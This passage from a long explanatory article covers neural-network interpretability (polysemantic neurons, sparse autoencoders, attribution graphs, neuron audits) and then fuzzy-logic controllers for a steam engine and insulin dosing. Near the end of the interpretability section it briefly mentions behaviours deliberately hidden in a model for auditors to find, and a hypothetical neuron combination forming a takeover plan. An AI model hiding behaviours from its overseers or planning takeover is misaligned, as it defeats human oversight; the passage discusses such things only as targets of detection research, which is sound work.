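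Even so, working out the algorithm was slow. Yip and colleagues trained a network of similar size in 11 to 12 minutes on one graphics card, but Nanda and colleagues report that analysing theirs took "significant amounts of manual effort". Five people wrote the paper, including Tom Lieberum, who noticed the repeating patterns, Neel Nanda, who worked out the algorithm from the weights, and Lawrence Chan, who checked how far the results held for other small networks. Nearly four years later, researchers were still publishing corrections and additions. Larger networks may use the algorithm too, since *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a language model that adds with circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. But McCracken and colleagues still list basic open questions about the toy networks, including how many neurons each frequency needs and why a trained embedding reduces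 the number of frequencies so sharply.

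## Large language models: how much of the inside can be read

The network that learned modular addition was a transformer with 512 neurons, trained on one task. A large language model is also a transformer, but it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in all kinds of text. GPT-2 XL, an early model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, and the largest current models have millions. For each token of the input, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Each neuron computes an activation from that list, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the activation, and adds the result to the token's list.

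Many neurons did not seem to stand for one recognisable thing. If every neuron did, a person could read a prediction as a chain of plain statements. For example, one neuron would detect that the text is about sailing and make the word "harbour" more likely.

### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If its activation is 3 and a later neuron gives it a weight of 2, it adds 6 to the later neuron's sum, but a reader can't tell whether the 6 is evidence of a cat or a car. Nobody can say what the weight means on its own, so the network is not decomposable. This also makes repairs harder, because an engineer who lowers the weight to correct a mistake about cats also changes how the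 network treats cars. In the pneumonia model, an analyst could redraw the asthma graph without changing the others.

*What are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers tested whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects some property they share. If that property were sleekness, for example, the neuron should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The article reports that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars.

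The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. In the version below, the five patterns point in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon:

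| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| bridge | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tuesday | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To test for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If the text is about a dog, the activations are 1 and 0. The tests then give 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and rain, and −0.81 for the other two concepts, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves only dog. Neuron A means little by itself, because it is active for dogs, apples and rain.

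The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If dog and bridge are both present, the activations are 0.19 and 0.59. The test for apple gives 0.62, while the tests for dog and bridge give only 0.19 each. This kind of packing works only if most concepts are absent from most texts.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

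### Dictionaries of features

If concepts are patterns across neurons, a researcher can try to recover the patterns. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the activations x of one layer and describes them using a much longer list of features:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f1d1 + f2d2 + ... + fmdm

Each f is the strength of one feature, and each d is the pattern of activations that goes with it. Training adjusts W, b and the patterns to minimise

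|x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so only a few describe any one input. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic (2023) applied this method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and obtained more than 4,000 features. A rater scored how clearly each feature or neuron stood for something, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, using up to 34 million features (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024). Even the largest set of features was incomplete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of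 them.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes other problems that emerged as more groups built dictionaries. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the label. Attempts to use the features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone* also cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

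In the two-neuron example, a dictionary can pick out the wrong features. Activations of 0.19 and 0.59 equal dog plus bridge, but they also equal 0.62 times apple. The penalty is 2 for the first description and 0.62 for the second, so training favours a weakly active apple feature even though the text mentions a dog and a bridge. Such collisions should be rarer with thousands of neurons, which leave more room. Still, the penalty reflects the researchers' preference for short descriptions, and the activations alone don't show that the network divides things up in the same way.

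Some teams responded by changing their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team worked out the modular-addition algorithm and who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes judging methods by how well they do on testable safety-related tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activations directly into sentences, because researchers still have to interpret the output of the earlier tools. These sentences are easier to read, but they are post-hoc explanations and may not be faithful to the model.

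### Tracing one prediction

A dictionary lists what a layer represents but doesn't show how the model gets from one layer to the next. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs. They trained features to imitate the neurons' calculation and used them in place of the neurons. For a given prompt, they held fixed how much the model attended to each earlier token, so that each feature's input became a sum of contributions from earlier features. The graph shows the largest contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted word.

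Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas and for "state" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". A weaker arrow went directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This was the result expected from the graph, which is much stronger evidence for that reading than plausibility alone.

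Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism. The method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The features also reproduce the neurons' output imperfectly, which leaves some of the calculation unexplained.

This kind of tracing may not require dictionaries of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its calculations as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

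### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In 2022 Anthropic tried a different activation function, the fixed function inside each neuron. According to *Anthropic's SoLU*, this change let a person quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, with no loss of performance. But it may have made some other features harder to find.

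In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They wrote simple tasks about Python code, and for each task they deleted as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

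One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first layer of the circuit, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and a second distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines the prediction. A person can follow the whole calculation, as with modular addition, but this task comes from real text.

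Gao and colleagues estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps few neurons active at a time, and reports similarly small circuits in a model of ordinary language. For a story that continued "for something to eat", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in "eat". Some responded to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to a character's hunger, and the last few raised the probability of "eat". Of 15 further examples, 14 needed fewer than 50 neurons to reach the same standard, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains only one prediction, so these circuits leave out most of the model's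 ability.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay arguing that ordinary networks had been readable all along. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper on the cat-and-car neuron and later started OpenAI's project to interpret neurons automatically.

In the essay Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's. The explanation therefore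 covers images that nobody had used to come up with it, which is evidence of a kind that the older test for sleekness had failed to find. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. A later neuron that needs to tell cats from cars therefore has to get that information elsewhere, but the weight it places on this neuron now has a meaning.

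Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all mostly interpretable. The smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate neurons for each kind. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons should instead represent unrelated things with the same neuron. This is strong evidence against superposition in this network, though an image classifier with limited categories is a much easier case than a language model.

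For language models, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then acquires related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. A second neuron, quoted in the blogger thezvi's review of Cammarata's essay, responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali. The addresses turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words.

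### Why the percentages don't match

The essay's most quoted number is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that another 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from a preliminary audit. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure.

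| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons whose written description predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | poles with one main job | about 90% |

The first and last rows differ in the model, the unit and the test. In 2023 a language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. A neuron could fail because its meaning was muddled or because the description was poor. The newer audits test whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common, which is easier to satisfy. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the pass rate. If 90% of poles had one job each, and a neuron's two poles were independent, each pole would have one job in only 81% of neurons,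 and in some of those the two jobs could be unrelated.

The two GPT-2 XL rows at least concern the same model. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance explains almost none of the difference between them. The difference comes from better tools and a different standard, and we can't tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed. The same problem affects the 35% that Anthropic found in 2022, which depended on whether a person could quickly form a hypothesis. Thezvi likewise concludes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

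Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The essay gives a single number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. Nanda thinks the standard is too loose and considers several of the essay's examples still polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

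### Can a description predict a neuron?

A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each input, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a description can concentrate on the strong activations. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others in its effect on the model. Some were polysemantic, with several roles and no dominant one.

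AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the label "chemistry" would separate the neuron's passages from random text even if the neuron responded only to the names of acids. A stricter test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the ones a model guessed, word by word, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much of a neuron's effect when it is strongly active, but miss over a quarter of it.

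*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it raises the probability of "John". An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

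A reader can often say what a neuron contributes, even when its inputs look like a mixture, but still needs a separate explanation of when the neuron becomes active. Facts add a further complication, because making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable.

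### Groups of neurons

A calculation usually takes several neurons working together, so a list of single neurons doesn't explain it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without deciding beforehand what they should do. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, and estimated which neurons most influenced the next word in each. They then grouped the neurons that appeared together unusually often and tested the groups on new text.

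One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Change to the six layers | Median divergence |
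|---|---|
| remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| keep only the six, plus four that are active in much of the text | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers produced nearly all of those layers' effect at that point in the text. Removing six random neurons had little effect. For "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicted "essential", but without the group it predicted "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an".

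The group also shows why testing one neuron at a time can mislead. On 100 prompts, the strongest of the six neurons alone kept the divergence to 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing. But removing it from the full group made almost no difference, because the others compensated. An experimenter who switched off neurons one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

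Other groups of neurons add or multiply. Removing one group of 42 neurons made the model complete "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. Shilov and colleagues required that removing a group substantially change the prediction, and that keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers preserve the prediction. Groups of at most 128 neurons met this standard for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. On 3.3% of prompts, one group accounted for at least twelve layers.

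Those figures are low partly because the method is new. It examines only the last position in the text, so it misses neurons that respond to a number earlier in a sum. It also assigns each neuron to only one group at each setting of the search. Shilov and colleagues stress that the 10.3% is not an upper limit. But that figure includes partial explanations, since accounting for one of the 32 layers is enough. The groups also leave out the attention steps that move information between words.

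### Readable parts and a complete picture

At present, researchers can get, for most neurons in a mid-sized language model, a short description that predicts much of the neuron's strong activity. They can trace a whole prediction through the model for some prompts, mostly those that need only short, simple calculations. Nobody can explain any full-sized language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained a network trained on modular addition.

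Nanda's main objection to the optimism about Cammarata's essay is that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the number of possible combinations supports the point. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, and describing each neuron doesn't explain what the combinations do.

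Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. On this view, mapping a whole network may be easier than hunting for one vague concept such as deception, whose building blocks nobody knows in advance. The an-and-vowel group supports this a little, since the roles of its six neurons make sense together. The low coverage of the groups found so far suggests that most of the network is still unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and this part of it highly speculative.

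Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%. Hilton is probably asking how much of the calculation someone can explain, while Cammarata is counting parts that have a recognisable job. Researchers could know what nearly every part does without being able to explain how the parts work together.

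A partial reading is enough for many practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Finding such a behaviour is much more informative than finding none, because a hidden behaviour may depend on neurons or combinations that nobody has read.

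## A fuzzy controller written by experts

The parts of a fuzzy rule base are described from the start, because people write them as IF-THEN rules that a computer then turns into numbers. Researchers who study a language model have to look for such descriptions after training. Engineers first controlled a real machine with fuzzy rules in London in the early 1970s, and doctors later used the method to dose insulin.

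### Rules for a steam engine

In a 1974 doctoral thesis at Queen Mary College, *Artificial intelligence in the control of real dynamic systems*, Assilian tried to get a computer to run a model steam engine. The computer had to hold the boiler's pressure and the engine's speed at fixed targets by adjusting a heater and a throttle. Assilian first tried programs that learned by copying a person at the controls, but they learned too slowly and erratically. The person knew good ways to run the engine but had trouble expressing them as numbers.

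Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) had provided a way to do so. A fuzzy set is a class with a membership function that gives each object a degree of membership from 0 to 1, so a pressure can be "a little low" to degree 0.8. According to Lee's (1990) survey, *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, Zadeh set out a rationale for fuzzy control in 1972.

Assilian's controller took four inputs every ten seconds: how far the pressure and the speed were from their targets, and how fast each of those distances was changing. It had two outputs, a change in the heat of up to seven steps either way and a change in the throttle of up to two. Two of the heater rules, in plainer words, were:

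- IF the pressure is far below target and is not approaching it quickly, THEN increase the heat a lot.
- IF the pressure is just below target and is approaching it quickly, THEN reduce the heat by a medium amount.

The rules came from Assilian, who had built the engine's electronics and run many tests on it, although lecture slides from Mustansiriyah University attribute them to experienced human operators. Assilian divided the possible situations into areas and wrote down what to do in each. Eight words for each distance and seven for each rate of change allow 3,136 combinations, but Assilian needed only 22 rules because the heater rules did not depend on the speed and the throttle rules did not depend on the pressure.

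On the first attempt, the pressure rose well but then drifted around its target. The program had recorded which rules contributed to each action, so Assilian could find the cause. One rule left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was near its target and drifting slowly in either direction, so the drift continued. Assilian narrowed that rule, strengthened two others and added four. Assilian also deleted two throttle rules that had sometimes kept the speed just short of its target.

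The resulting 24 rules controlled the engine about as well as a conventional controller designed from a mathematical model. Assilian found it difficult to choose between the two, although the comparison used only the best runs of one small engine. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) report that the rules did far better than they had expected. Industry soon took an interest. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, the proceedings of a workshop that Mamdani helped to organise in 1976, contains about eight papers on fuzzy control that grew out of this research.

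### From words to a dose

The following insulin example uses invented numbers and is not a guide to dosing. Suppose a patient's glucose is 170 mg/dl and rising by 1 mg/dl a minute.

The first step turns these numbers into words. In this example, the membership function for "high" increases linearly from 0 at 120 mg/dl to 1 at 200, while the one for "in range" decreases from 1 to 0 over the same interval. A glucose of 170 mg/dl is therefore 50/80 = 0.625 "high" and 0.375 "in range". Membership in "rising" increases linearly from 0 when glucose is level to 1 at 2 mg/dl a minute, while membership in "steady" decreases from 1 to 0. A trend of 1 mg/dl a minute is therefore 0.5 "rising" and 0.5 "steady".

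The second step is to calculate how far each rule applies. Each rule joins two conditions with "and", so this is usually the smaller of the degrees to which the two conditions hold.

| IF glucose is ... and the trend is ... | Degree | THEN give | Degree × dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| in range, steady | 0.375 | 0 units | 0 |
| in range, rising | 0.375 | 0.5 units | 0.19 |
| high, steady | 0.5 | 1 unit | 0.50 |
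| high, rising | 0.5 | 2 units | 1.00 |
| total | 1.75 | | 1.69 |

The last step blends the four doses into a weighted average, 1.69/1.75, or about 0.96 units.

With the fuzzy rules, a reading of 172 instead of 170 raises the dose by only 0.02 units. If "high" had a sharp edge at 170, the dose would jump as glucose crossed it. Some insulin controllers do work this way. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) describes one that switches insulin on or off when the rate of change crosses a threshold.

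### Two kinds of output

In the insulin example the THEN part of each rule is a number. This is the simplest form of a Takagi-Sugeno controller, which takes its name from Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno. The THEN part can also be a formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. The fourth rule might become

dose = 0.02 × (glucose − 120) + 0.5 × trend

which gives 1.5 units at 170 mg/dl and a rise of 1 mg/dl a minute. The blended dose would then be 0.82 units. A formula lets one rule cover a wide range of glucose values smoothly, but a doctor will find 0.02 and 0.5 harder to judge than "2 units".

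In a Mamdani controller, such as the one for the steam engine, the THEN part of each rule is a word with its own membership function. Assilian's table for a "medium" increase in heat gives degree 1 to an increase of four steps, 0.7 to three or five, and 0.2 to two or six. When a rule only partly applies, the controller cuts off the top of this curve at the degree to which the rule applies. It then combines the cut-off curves of all the rules by taking the highest value at each step.

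Suppose the pressure is one step below target and drifting away by one step. Assilian's published tables show that three of the tuned heater rules apply:

| Rule, shortened | Degree | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a little below target, steady or drifting away slowly | 0.8 | medium increase |
| just below target, drifting away slowly | 0.6 | small increase |
| almost on target, steady | 0.5 | no change |

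Combining the three cut-off curves gives this fuzzy set:

| Change in heat, steps | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The heater needs a single number. Most later Mamdani controllers take the centre of the set, the average of the steps weighted by their degrees, which here is 2.7 steps. Assilian took the peak, 4 steps. With the same rules and curves, taking the peak adds about 50% more heat.

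The full set also helps the designer. Assilian pointed out that two separate peaks are a sign of contradictory rules, and a low, flat shape is a sign that no rule fits the situation well. The designer cannot see either problem from a single number. If one rule gave a large increase and another an equally large decrease, the centre would lie near no change, which matches neither rule.

### Fuzzy rules for insulin

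The survey by Takahashi, Xiao and Hu (2008), *A Survey of Insulin-Dependent Diabetes*, describes a controller with ten rules. It has four words for the concentration of glucose, from "overlow" to "overhigh", four for its rate of change, and five for the dose, from "zero" to "most". Three of the rules are:

- IF the rate is overlow THEN the dose is zero.
- IF the concentration is overhigh and the rate is low THEN the dose is little.
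- IF the concentration is overhigh and the rate is highest THEN the dose is most.

A doctor can discuss these rules without training in control engineering. The first rule gives no insulin when glucose is falling fast, even if it is still very high. This is cautious because earlier insulin may be causing the fall. The rule ignores the concentration, so it covers four of the sixteen combinations of words, which shows how ten rules can cover them all.

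Richard Mauseth, a paediatric endocrinologist with 35 years of medical practice, put a doctor's judgement into a controller more directly. The father of one of his patients recruited him and an engineer to build it, according to the diabetes charity JDRF's *A Father's Formula*. According to *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* (Dermawan and Purbayanto, 2022), an expert clinician set the doses for combinations of the glucose level, its rate of change and its acceleration. These combinations form a dosing matrix, a table meant to cover every situation a person with diabetes would normally meet.

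Three sensor readings are enough to calculate all three quantities. Readings of 150, 158 and 170, taken five minutes apart, give a level of 170, a latest rise of 12 and an earlier rise of 8, so the rise has grown by 4. If the middle reading is 161 instead, the rises are 11 and then 9, and glucose appears to be rising more slowly. Acceleration is easy to explain to a doctor but harder to measure, and an error of 3 mg/dl is enough to make the controller use a different part of the table.

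*Use of a "fuzzy logic" controller in a closed-loop artificial pancreas* (Mauseth, Hirsch and colleagues, 2013) presents the lack of differential equations as an advantage, because it has been hard to include illness and stress in equations for glucose and insulin. *Proposed Clinical Application for Tuning Fuzzy Logic Controller of Artificial Pancreas* (Mauseth, Wang and colleagues, 2010) gave physicians a personalization factor, a single number for fitting the controller to a patient. Physicians already adjust doses to a patient's response to insulin, eating habits, daily schedule and fear of low glucose, and they can use the factor to do this. The factor scales the controller's output, as *Simulations of a Model-Based Fuzzy Control System for Glycemic Control in Diabetes* (Boldișor and Coman, 2015) explains. If the table gives 0.96 units and the physician sets the factor to halve doses,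 the patient gets 0.48. This is very easy to understand, but one factor cannot make a controller more cautious after exercise and less cautious after meals.

Changes of that kind have to be made in the table. The review *Transforming Diabetes Care Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a test in which ten people with type 1 diabetes ate pizza or exercised while Mauseth's controller dosed their insulin. After nine meal sessions and four exercise sessions, the team adjusted the dosing matrix based on the results. In eight further meal sessions and nine exercise sessions, average glucose was better after both pizza and exercise, and people spent more time in the normal range. The test was small, but the team could improve the controller as Assilian had, by finding which entries had caused poor results and changing them.

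The developers of the MD-Logic system wrote its fuzzy rules with medical staff, aiming to keep glucose between 80 and 120 mg/dl. The rules use current and predicted glucose levels and past and predicted trends. They output a percentage change to the patient's usual background insulin and the share of a calculated extra dose to give, rather than a dose in units. A separate module then refines the recommendation to reach a specific glucose target. *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use* (2015) adds that the system includes a learning algorithm, personal settings and alarms for low or persistently high glucose.

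Earlier trials had found MD-Logic safe and effective in hospital, at diabetes camps and at home. In this later study, people who used it at home for four nights worried less about low glucose, were highly satisfied and found it easier to use than before. These results are evidence that people came to trust the system, but they didn't need to read its rules to do so. The trials tested the whole system, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the other modules.

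Fuzzy logic has since found another use in insulin pumps, where it helps detect meals. Most pumps still need the user to report each meal, and Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that try to remove this need. Several detect a meal from its effects, using fuzzy sets for glucose, its rate of change and its acceleration. Ibrahim and colleagues consider rule-based methods simple and computationally light, but find that they often cope badly with differences between people and with unexpected eating.

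### Checking a rule and checking a dose

A doctor can look at the rule "high and rising: 2 units" and object that it should be 1.5. This is an advantage over a neural network that outputs a dose. But in the invented example, a patient gets exactly 2 units only if glucose is at least 200 mg/dl and rising by at least 2 mg/dl a minute. In most other situations the dose is a blend of several rules' doses, and it also depends on choices that do not appear in the rules.

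| Change to the example | Dose at 170 mg/dl, rising 1 mg/dl a minute |
|---|---|
| none | 0.96 units |
| "and" multiplies the degrees, instead of taking the smaller | 1.03 units |
| "high" reaches 1 at 180 mg/dl, instead of 200 | 1.19 units |
| "high and rising" gives 3 units, instead of 2 | 1.25 units |

Moving the curve for "high" raises the dose by 23% without changing the wording of any of the four rules. A doctor would have to check the curves as well as the rules, and it is much harder to say from experience whether 170 is "high" to degree 0.6 or 0.8 than whether 2 units is too much. Assilian preferred to tune the rules and leave the curves alone, because changing a curve changes the effect of every rule that uses the word, and the designer then has to check them all again.

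Several rules can also interact in ways that nobody intended. According to Assilian's tables, when the pressure is as far below target as the scale allows, the heat changes as follows:

| Speed at which the pressure approaches target, in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heat, in steps | +7 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +6 | 0 |

A sensible operator would add less heat the faster the pressure was already recovering. The controller does this except at a speed of 5, where it adds more. The only rule that applies at that speed is the one for pressure that is *not* approaching quickly, and it applies to a degree of only 0.2. Assilian's method uses the position of the peak and ignores its height, so a rule that barely applies has almost its full effect. A weighted average has the same weakness when only one rule applies, because dividing by the total degree cancels that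 rule's degree. At a speed of 6 no rule applies, and the controller does not change the heat.

This probably did no harm, since the heater reached full power early in the climb in the recorded runs. But each rule involved looks reasonable by itself, and the flaw appears only when someone works through the numbers. Only a few rules apply at once and the arithmetic is short, so a person can calculate one of the controller's decisions by hand, but checking all of them requires a computer.

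### Instructions without an account of the body

A rule base contains an expert's instructions but not the expert's knowledge of the engine or the body. Assilian's third version of the controller, for example, had new rules that kept the throttle nearly closed until the pressure had built up. The speed stayed low at first, as intended, but when the throttle opened, the pressure lagged because the engine was using more steam and no rule added heat to replace it. Assilian worked this out from the physics of the boiler, which the rules did not contain. The remedy was a rule to increase the heat whenever the throttle opened, which would have required the controller to have its own actions among its inputs.

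The four invented insulin rules have a similar and more dangerous gap, because they take no account of insulin already given. If glucose stayed at 170 and kept rising by 1 mg/dl a minute, a pump that applied the rules every five minutes would deliver 0.96 units each time, or about 11.6 units in an hour, before the first dose had taken full effect. Someone who knows how slowly insulin acts can spot this gap by reading the list of inputs. The ten-rule controller in Takahashi and colleagues' survey also has only glucose and its rate of change as inputs, though its rule for fast falls gives some protection once the insulin starts to work.

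The rules also cannot predict what a dose will do. The minimal model let a reader calculate how a change in insulin sensitivity would shift steady glucose, but a fuzzy controller has no number for insulin sensitivity. If the patient's sensitivity halves, the rules give the same dose for the same readings, and the doctor has to notice the higher glucose and turn up the personalization factor. To see how a fuzzy controller would affect patients, Boldișor and Coman had to simulate the patients with the equations of the minimal model and a carbohydrate term from another model.

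Because the rules are instructions, glucose records can show whether patients did well with them, but can't support them as a description of the body in the way that Bergman's lymph measurements supported the delay in insulin's action. Another expert could write different rules and curves that give nearly the same doses. In the example, raising the dose for "high and rising" to about 2.8 units has the same effect at 170 mg/dl as moving the curve for "high", and only readings at other levels would distinguish the two versions.

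### Rules that nobody outside can read

These checks need the rules, the curves, the meaning of "and" and the method of blending, which patients and doctors may not have for a commercial pump. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023) describes fuzzy logic as the less common approach, with rules that reflect the reasoning of experienced diabetes practitioners. It compares systems from five manufacturers and labels none as fuzzy. Four use model predictive control, and Medtronic's uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets insulin from how far glucose is from its target, how much that distance has accumulated over time and how fast glucose is changing.

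Dermawan and Purbayanto nevertheless write that MD-Logic runs in a recent advanced system that adjusts background insulin and gives automatic correction doses. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G also gives automatic corrections, which Lakshman and colleagues call "model based", while *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2023) describes the 780G simply as a PID system. None of the three reviews gives the rules of a commercial product, and a doctor cannot check a pump's rules knowing only that it uses fuzzy logic.

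## Fuzzy rules learned from data, and networks rewritten as rules

Assilian and Mauseth could write their rules because they knew how to run the engine or dose the insulin. For many problems nobody has that knowledge, or an expert can state the rules but not the exact curves that define the words in them. In 1993 Jyh-Shing Roger Jang published ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which sets the numbers in a fuzzy rule base by training it like a neural network.

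### A rule base trained as a network

Back-propagation, the usual training method for neural networks, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, point out that this works for any model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. A Takagi-Sugeno rule base with smooth membership functions is such a model, and ANFIS represents it as a five-layer network.

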